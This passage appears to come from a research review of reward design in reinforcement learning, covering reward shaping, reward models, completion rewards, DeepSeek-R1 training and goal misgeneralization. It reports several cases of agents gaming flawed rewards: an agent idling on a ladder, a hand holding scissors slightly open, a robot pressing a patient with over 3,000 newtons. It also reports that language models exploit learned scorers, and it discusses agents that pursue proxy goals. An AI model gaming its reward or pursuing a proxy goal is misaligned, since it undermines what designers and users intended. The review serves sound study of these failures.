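Marklund and colleagues' theorem is about a specific error, which is to mix up the reward in a state with the state's *value*. The value, V*, is the total reward above the long-run average that an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the best policy. If the nest's value is set at 0, the tunnel's is 97.06 and the cheese's is 99.03. The tunnel's value is so high because the cheese is only one step away. A mistaken reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with value if

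c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the reward, which makes no difference in a process that never ends. The number β is the degree of conflation.

In the worked example, a β of about 0.02 is enough to keep the mouse in the tunnel. At 0.03, the tunnel's reward becomes 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97.06, or about 1.94 per step, while a round trip now averages about 1.00. The theorem extends this to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, showing that if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the mistaken reward earns a true average reward of −1.

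The same values would be harmless if used as potentials in Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, which rewards changes in value, so a mouse that sits in the tunnel gets nothing extra. Under conflation, the mouse receives the tunnel's value as reward on every step it stays there.

The environment is this sensitive because the agent can rarely visit the high-reward state and can easily stay in, or return to, a state with high value but poor reward. Tasks with a completion reward often limit visits to the high-reward state, since the episode ends when the agent succeeds. It is less common for a task to have a high-value, poor-reward state that the agent can easily stay in or return to. Marklund and colleagues proved the theorem only for their three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict to hold exactly in real systems.

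### Reward models that absorb value

Means and ends can be conflated even if nobody writes a bonus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour (or pairs of answers from a language model), and a reward model learns to predict their choices. But people often choose something for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she dislikes vegetables but wants to be healthy, an assistant that infers that she likes vegetables has mistaken her means for her end. It will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

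In their model of such choices, the appeal of a clip is the reward earned during it plus the value of the state it leads to. The probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

σ( [rewards in h + V* at the end of h] − [rewards in h′ + V* at the end of h′] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The usual training method leaves out the V* terms and assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips.

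Suppose someone compares two clips of a mouse that starts in the nest. In one it stays there, and in the other it moves to the tunnel. The viewer strongly prefers the second clip because cheese comes next, but the reward model attributes the preference to the tunnel itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. The learned reward is then 97 higher in the tunnel than in the nest on every step, and the mouse stays in the tunnel even if the reward for the cheese is barely more than the penalty of 1 for reaching it. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the model learns a mixture of reward and value, but the three-state example shows that a mixture can be enough to cause this failure.

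Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something like this in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right beneath a suspect's window without catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues interpret both behaviors as conflation. In Private Eye, however, the agent sometimes jumped and missed, and the reward model may also have rewarded near misses.

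They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model learns to reward one-minute abstentions, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by never moving on to two minutes. A provider would presumably notice and fix this particular case. The risk of such loops is greatest for agents that act over many steps and can return to the same situation, and lower for a chatbot that gets one score per answer.

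It might be better for the reward model to learn the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one available in that situation. Rewarding an agent with the exact advantage leaves the best policies unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which agents did poorly when the learned advantages were only approximately right.

### Rewards by trial and error

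Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how it is achieved. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the textbook breaks this rule by adding an exploration bonus to one of its agents. Practitioners also break it routinely. Of 24 experts Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which usually means training an agent, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward until the behaviour improves.

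The experiments used a small grid world in which an agent has 200 steps to keep itself fed. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

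Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did on the true score. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. They call a reward function *overfit* if it beats some alternative with the learner the designer used for testing but loses to it across learners in general. Much of the evidence on dense rewards is therefore hard to interpret, because when a dense reward works well in an experiment, its success may depend on the algorithm it was tuned for.

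They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the same task. 68% overfit their rewards, and 53% wrote rewards whose best policy was not the intended one, even though the world had at most a few dozen cells. Many had treated the reward as a grade for each situation, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up. For example, giving 0.5 for "not thirsty" and 1 for "fed" ranks the two correctly, but if the food is far from the water, an agent may collect more in total by standing at the water and drinking for all 200 steps.

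Researchers working on self-driving cars have made similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and judged that 13 of them used reward shaping. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, or to avoid changing lanes. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In a later talk, Knox looked more closely at eight of the papers that used reward shaping. None of them separated the guidance from the true objective or used a recognized safe method.

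The talk also compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Any passenger would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions that allow the comparison give the crash a higher return. One of the seven gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

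Removing the shaping rewards would not by itself solve this problem. Knox gives another example with rewards of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards depend only on the outcome and rank the three outcomes correctly. But a car that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 4, higher than the parked car's 0. Without rewards for intermediate steps, the designer still has to choose how much each outcome is worth relative to the others.

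### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In a system called Eureka, a model reads a task description, writes several reward functions as code, and revises the most successful one based on how the trained agents behaved. The results vary widely even within one round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that eight rewards Eureka wrote for the same button-pressing task produced agents with success rates from 0% to 89%.

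Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, measured how often such rewards failed on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. The agent scored highly while failing the task with 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions. In one case, it had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward function included a term for how open they were. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward. Another 21.2% of the reward functions gave no useful signal, and the agent learned almost nothing. For a newer system, URDP, the figures were 4.7% and 12.6%.

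These rates describe the rewards the systems generated, not the agents an engineer would end up using. Eureka trains agents on many candidate rewards and keeps the reward whose agent does best on a separate measure of the task, so it can discard many of the failures. The dense reward speeds up learning, and the separate measure is used to decide whether to keep that reward. Knox lists this arrangement among the safe ways to use shaping, but it works only as well as the separate measure.

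*A Bird's-Eye View* shows what can happen when that measure is flawed. The researchers watched policies trained with machine-written rewards and rated how naturally they performed their tasks. On simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Some of the figures flailed wildly. The researchers also scripted one figure that hopped along facing backward and another that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. A robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both of them authors, rated the policies, but the force reading is hard to dispute.

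### When partial credit stalls learning

Learning can be slow even when the reward ranks every policy correctly, and training on a reward with errors can be faster than training on the true one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with policy gradients. In the paper's simplest setting, the answers have no features in common, and the push each answer receives equals its probability times its advantage.

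Suppose a model gives the best answer to a question 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time, and one of many bad answers the rest of the time. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.62. The best answer has an advantage of 1.62 and gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016. The mediocre answer has an advantage of 1.42, but its push is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, more than seventeen times as strong. The mediocre answer becomes so much more common that the best answer's probability falls. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and there is hardly any push left.

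If the designer had wrongly given the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer would have had a positive advantage, and the model would have moved straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in learning time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They call this a beneficial error. Other errors are benign, such as a wrong reward for an answer the model almost never gives, though this error may stop being benign if a later model gives the answer more often. Harmful errors include the familiar case of a high reward for a bad answer, and also a middling reward for a bad answer that is common enough to attract the policy for a while.

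The proof assumes a very simple policy, a single question and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues therefore also trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward got it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

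The pattern has exceptions. In some of their runs with one easy and one hard instruction, the model quickly learned to follow both with partial credit but failed to with the all-or-nothing reward. Zhu and colleagues' video model also did better on FlowFree with a graded reward. Shang and colleagues' theory partly explains these results, because a mediocre answer need not get in the way of learning the best one if the two have a lot in common. A half-finished FlowFree path in the right place is a start on the solution, but a response that follows the easy instruction may be no closer to following the hard one.

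### Guidance as a hint

Christiano accepts that an agent with a rare reward needs guidance along the way, but he would treat that guidance as a hint, not as part of the goal. The algorithm would mostly optimize the hint early in training, then gradually shift to the real reward. Partial credit, shaping and demonstrations can all serve as hints. He hopes algorithms will eventually learn for themselves how to use such hints.

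Fading out the naive bonus eventually makes eating the better choice for the mouse beside the cheese, but the mouse may not learn to eat. With a bonus of b per step closer, eating at once returns 1 + b and pacing forever returns about 9.74b. Pacing is better at b = 0.2, and eating is better once b falls below about 0.11. If the mouse has become almost certain to pace by then, it will hardly ever try the cheese, and once the bonus is gone nearly all its attempts will score zero. A hint therefore has to bring the agent to the real reward fairly often before the hint fades.

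Knox recommends a similar separation: designers should first write a reward with no shaping, then add any guidance as a separate function and plot both returns during training. If the return with guidance rises while the true return falls, the agent is collecting rewards for intermediate steps at the expense of the task. Designers can reward steps without distorting what the agent learns if they use a potential function or withdraw the guidance in time, but the completion reward still defines the task.

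## Whether completion rewards produce more general policies

A designer who withdraws guidance in time, or uses guidance that cancels out, still trains for the completion reward. Whether this makes the policy more general depends on what "general" means. Completion rewards sometimes produce better policies on the training task, and they make one training scheme easy to reuse across many tasks. The evidence that they help a policy cope with new situations is much weaker.

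### Better policies on the same task

The main evidence comes from Vasan and colleagues, who trained a simulated arm 30 times with each of their three rewards. The minimum-time policies reached the target two to three times faster than the guided ones and stayed on it longer.

These setups differed in when episodes ended as well as in reward. Episodes with the guiding and contact rewards always lasted 1,000 steps, whereas a minimum-time episode ended when the arm reached the target and had nearly stopped. An arm that has learned to stop will stay on the target longer. The contact reward is also sparse, but its policies did about as well as the guided ones or slightly better, and worse than the minimum-time ones. On two real robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the guided ones. The threefold improvement therefore comes from one formulation in one simulator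 and should not be credited to sparse rewards in general.

The guiding reward also doesn't seem to have favoured the wrong behaviour, unlike the bonus for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. On the hard task, the minimum-time policies outscored the guided ones even on the guiding reward, but training on that reward failed to find these better policies.

Vasan and colleagues also found that the time limit affects how often an untrained arm hits the target by chance. When time runs out, the arm moves to a new starting position and tries again for the same target. A longer limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but it also lets the arm stay stuck for longer in an unhelpful position. On one real arm, an untrained policy averaged 13.0 hits in 20,000 steps with a 6-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit. In simulation, the limits that gave more hits also led to better learning. Counting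 hits on a robot takes at most 35 minutes, so an engineer can quickly find out whether a completion reward is likely to work.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced a way to learn from failed attempts. The policy receives the goal as part of its input. Suppose a mouse sets out for the north corner of a maze and ends up in the east corner. The algorithm stores the attempt once with the north corner as the goal, where every step earns −1, and again with the east corner as the goal, where the last step earns 0. The second record is valid because the goal doesn't affect where each move takes the mouse. From many such records, the policy learns how to reach places in general, including the north corner.

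In a toy version of the problem, the agent has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so random flipping will almost never produce the right one. An ordinary learner could handle only 13 bits, while the same learner with hindsight replay easily handled 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The learner solved none with the completion reward alone. With hindsight replay, it solved all three almost perfectly, though half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper.

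Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the completion reward with rewards based on the object's distance from the target. They tried distance and squared distance, and rewarded either closeness or progress. No agent trained with these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, which they attribute to the penalty for moving it the wrong way. *ARCHER* (2018), which modifies hindsight replay, also reports lower final performance with a shaped reward than with sparse ones.

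These results count against simple distance rewards, but they don't show that guidance is harmful in general. The shaped rewards replaced the completion reward, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell's safe form adds to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful dense rewards for tasks like these tend to be more complicated than the ones they tested. Hindsight replay also makes the completion reward much easier to learn from, because the reward is no longer rare, though it still depends only on the result.

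An engineer can also use the two kinds of reward in sequence. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained a simulated arm to lift a block, starting with a dense reward and switching to a sparser one after a set number of episodes. The dense reward depended on the block's position, which a neural network estimated from a single camera with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The arm lifted the block in 65% of attempts when trained with only the dense reward, 60% with only the sparse reward, and 99% with the switch.

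The dense reward evidently did worse because of its errors. When Luo and colleagues computed it from the block's true position, the arm did as well as it did with the switch. Poor vision also hurt performance with the sparse reward. On a simpler task, reaching for the block, turning the camera by 10 degrees cut success from 95% to 33%, while the arm trained with the switch still succeeded every time. The "sparse" reward for lifting also gave credit for touching and grasping the block, so it was not a pure completion reward.

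### One recipe for many tasks

Completion rewards have their best record when "general" means that one training method works for many tasks. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the earlier AlphaGo program, which had learned partly from expert human games, by 100 games to 0. Its successor AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game, and nobody had to assign values to pieces or positions by hand.

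However, self-play and search also helped the program learn. Self-play kept wins common. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to match the moves that the search favoured, so it had something to learn from at every move even though the reward came only at the end. Such a search needs a way to predict the result of each move, which the rules of a board game provide but most real tasks lack.

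DeepSeek-AI applied a similar method to language models in 2025. During R1-Zero's training, a program compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company did not use a neural network to score the reasoning because models tend to find ways to exploit such scorers in large-scale training. It adds that the scorers take a lot of computation to retrain and complicate training.

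These objections apply to learned reward models whether they judge final answers or individual steps. They favour rewards from fixed rules, but a rule that reliably checked individual steps would also avoid them. *DeepSeek-R1* is therefore better evidence for using reliable checks than for using sparse rewards.

The scheme worked for mathematics, programming and logic, but the policy it produced was uneven. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek-AI built from the same base model with more conventional training, and with the finished R1:

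| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics competition | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following explicit instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| Open-ended requests, share of comparisons won | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero followed instructions less well than even the base model, which scored 58.6. To fix such weaknesses, DeepSeek-AI added demonstrations and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. A completion reward was enough to train a model that was strong at mathematics, but that model needed other kinds of training as well to become a useful assistant.

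Rewards at the end of an answer remain the norm for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a typical setup in which every intermediate token earns zero and the finished answer gets a score. That score may come from a fixed rule, a learned reward model or another language model acting as judge. Many of these rewards are therefore graded judgements of an outcome rather than pass-or-fail checks that the task is complete.

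### Transfer to new situations

To test transfer, researchers have to change something after training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers token by token. Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same partly trained model, which had 11 billion parameters and handled both text and images.

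In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through New York. It learned to give its turns as compass directions, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In further tests, the city or the colour of the cards changed.

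| What changed after training | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Card colour, cards given as images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Turning commands, navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Turning commands, navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
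| City, navigation from images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every test, while fine-tuning reduced it. The percentages for turning commands overstate how well the model navigated, because they measure accuracy on single actions, not whole routes. At 45% accuracy per action, a route of ten actions would succeed about 0.03% of the time, and in that test neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The test in new cities had only 18 routes, so its result was a rise from 3 successful routes to 14.

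Chu and colleagues credit outcome-based rewards in particular, but their experiment can't separate the effect of sparse reward from other differences between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, while a fine-tuned model copies someone else's answers. The model in the card game could also revise its answer after a message from the program that checks answers. With one try per problem, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new card values by only 0.48 points. With ten tries and the same amount of computation, the gain was 5.99 points.

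The rewards used in these experiments are an even bigger problem for the claim. In the navigation task, the model received a reward of 1 for each correct action and -1 for each wrong one. Training on this dense process reward produced the largest improvement in the table. The card game used something closer to an outcome reward, with a reward of 5 for a correct equation and penalties that varied by type of error. Its gains under new card values were about 3 points. These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can transfer better than imitation, but they provide almost no evidence that sparse rewards transfer better than dense ones.

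The training examples may explain part of the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also cites evidence that, for fairly small models, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can improve reasoning more than reinforcement learning does. But when Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on more varied examples, which included mistakes and the verifier's messages, it still got worse on the new card values.

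Varied training can matter a lot even when the reward stays the same. Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their lifting policy from the simulator to a physical arm, where it succeeded in two out of five trials. The policy had trained with exact positions and could not cope with small errors in the estimated position of the box. After they retrained it with random errors in its observations, it succeeded in all five trials. Five trials is a small sample, but both policies had the same completion reward, so the reward can't explain the difference.

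None of these studies trains the same agent once with a dense reward and once with a completion reward, then compares the results on unfamiliar tasks. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't cover new situations. A reward based on the designer's preferred route may well produce a policy that relies on that route, but a mouse with a completion reward can also come to rely on a fixed route if it always trains in the same maze.

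### New abilities or more reliable ones

A policy's generality may also predate reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this idea on several families of models, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measures *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The trained models did better than the base models when k was small, as it is when a user asks once, but worse when k was large.

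Training can make a model more reliable but narrow the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and training changes this to 90% on the first problem and 0% on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model solves only the first.

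The paper also finds that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It concludes that reinforcement learning does not give a model abilities its base model lacks, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers can. If that is right, these models' breadth comes mostly from pretraining, and the completion reward mainly selects among things the model could already do. This fits DeepSeek-AI's earlier result that training improved a model's most common answer but not its chance of being right at least once in several attempts.

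Success after many attempts is an imperfect measure of ability. If the answer to a maths problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it right at least once. Lucky guesses can't fully explain the paper's results, though, because it also covers programming tasks, where a random guess will hardly ever pass the tests.

Reliability is also hard to separate from ability on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. Training would then have enabled the model to do a new task by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. A completion reward on the full task could not produce this change directly, because in practice the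 model would never earn the reward. Training on shorter tasks first might make the change possible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Whether completion rewards produce more general policies is still disputed, and the answer may depend on how long training lasts and which tasks it includes. Either way, when a model does well after training on completion rewards, those rewards are not the only source of its generality.

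### Necessary, useful or cheaper

Completion rewards are not necessary for a policy that is strong and copes with unfamiliar opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to play a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. The program took about 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The researchers wanted to maximize the chance of winning, but they also rewarded intermediate events such as collecting resources. They wrote the reward at the start from their knowledge of the game, changed it little afterwards, and considered the extra signals important for successful training.

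OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in two straight games. It then played the public for four days, partly to test whether unusual tactics would defeat it, and won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it also won 99% of the remaining games. Its generality had limits, since it supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and hand-written scripts made some of its decisions. The designers subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so two teams that collected resources at the same rate earned no net reward for it. This may have helped prevent the endless loops that other intermediate rewards have caused.

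A dense reward can be learned instead of written by a designer. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses a sparse reward to rank an agent's attempts, then trains a network to give every step a reward that reproduces the ranking. The agent then trains on the network's rewards. On several simulated walking tasks, agents learned much faster this way than from the sparse reward directly, and sometimes about as fast as with a hand-written dense reward.

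Memarian and colleagues also prove that two rewards have the same best policies if they rank all possible attempts in the same order and the environment is deterministic. This can fail when outcomes are random. Knox's car crashed one time in ten, and with a crash penalty of 50, it still got more reward on average by driving than by staying parked. With a penalty of 100, arriving, parking and crashing rank in the same order as before, but the car should stay parked. The theorem also requires attempts that tie under one reward to tie under the other, so it does not cover a dense reward that ranks one failed attempt above another. Such a reward can still be safe in a deterministic environment, as long as every success ranks above every failure.

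Completion rewards are often useful, especially when people can recognize a good result but don't know the best way to reach it. They work best when the agent already succeeds sometimes, or when self-play, hindsight replay or an easier task can produce early successes. There is evidence that they improve performance on the training task, though this depends on the setup, and the evidence that they improve transfer is mostly indirect.

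The strongest argument that completion rewards produce more general policies is that they are easier to specify. Vasan and colleagues could use the same reward of −1 per step on four different robots, and DeepSeek-AI could use the same kind of check on many maths problems. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's progress to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than to large amounts of human annotation. Because a check is easy to reuse, designers can train on a much wider range of tasks, and that variety may improve transfer more than the sparseness of the reward does.

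But a reward that is easy to specify can be slow to evaluate. DeepSeek-AI did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was only moderately better than DeepSeek-V3 at fixing real software problems (49.2% against 42.0%). DeepSeek-AI also had no reliable way to check writing.

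## How a completion reward leaves the intended goal undetermined

A completion reward can teach the mouse the wrong goal even if it is correct in every training maze and its check for success has no loopholes. When the cheese is always in the top-right corner, a policy that looks for the cheese and one that heads for the corner make the same moves and earn the same return. The policy gradient depends only on those moves and returns, so it favours neither policy. Which policy the mouse learns depends on other factors, such as how its network processes images and what it learned earlier.

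### A coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, defined goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. In the best known, an agent played the video game CoinRun, where it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and everything else gave 0. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When it then played levels with the coin in random places, it still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

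When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. Placing it at random in more levels helped further. Training on 100,000 layouts did not have this effect earlier because the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

Success rates can hide this kind of failure, because an agent running right will often hit the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

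*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) studied whether a CoinRun agent could avoid such mistakes by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent cannot detect that the coin has moved.

More capable agents aren't necessarily more likely to pursue the intended goal. Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

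### Which goal the agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also ran the maze experiment, with much the same result. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. This helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Training can therefore leave a proxy in place even when it only roughly matches the intended goal.

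One training run can produce two different proxies. The CoinRun agent had one network, the policy, that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin, and the highest values when the agent was touching the end wall, so it had learned to value the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it all 114 times, so it had learned to move right.

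It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In another of their experiments, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a different set of mazes.

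Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in mazes that each contained a single object. Some agents trained on one object, while others trained on one and then another. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

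The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did, and crosses attracted the agents most.

Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. After training on a second object, agents kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second object's other feature. Swapping the order of the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. These experiments used toy mazes, but engineers also train large language models in stages, so a model's goals may also depend on rewards from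 earlier stages.

### Five mazes in a thousand

A designer who suspects a problem might move the cheese away from the corner in 5 of every 1,000 training mazes. Training would then favour the cheese-seeking mouse, but only slightly. If returns are *normalized* to lie between 0 and 1 in each maze, a mouse that always heads for the corner gets the best possible return in 995 mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the other five. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.5% of the normalized return. If training stops within 1% of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse.

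The loss can be much larger after training. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of the mazes where people use the mouse, the mouse could lose up to 95% of the normalized return.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They call each configuration of the environment, such as a single maze, a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. The other quantities are:

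- α, the share of C-distinguishing levels in training
- β, their share in deployment, when people use the trained agent
- ε, how far below the best possible average return training may stop

The remaining levels in both cases are non-distinguishing. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and loses more than βC of the true return there. The proof constructs a policy whose behaviour is best for the proxy in every level and also loses more than C in the distinguishing levels. Since the policy loses nothing in the other levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

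The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under ordinary training, but not that it is likely. The same 1% tolerance would also allow a mouse that seeks the cheese but sits still in one maze out of 200. The corner-seeking mouse is a more plausible outcome because "go to the corner" may be easier for a network to learn.

### Training on the worst mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, which is how far a policy's return in a level falls short of the best possible return there. In *minimax expected regret* training, an adversary looks for the mix of levels with the highest average regret, and the policy learns to minimize that worst case. If the mouse had learned to seek the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's average loss could then rise from 0.005 to nearly 1, and training could no longer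 stop at that policy.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that can observe which level it is in could, in principle, be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level, and so an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

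The guarantee depends on some strong assumptions. The designer must have distinguishing levels in which to train the agent, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the cheese is in the corner in every maze available before deployment, even a perfect adversary can't find a distinguishing level. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret, although small errors weaken the guarantee only in proportion to their size. If the agent can't observe everything about its level, the guarantee may weaken further.

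The adversary has to look for high regret rather than low return. A mouse gets no return in a maze where walls block off the cheese, but it has no regret either, since no policy could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low return, in most settings about 80% of its mazes were unsolvable, compared with 18% of mazes generated normally with the cheese in the corner. Mice trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary mazes.

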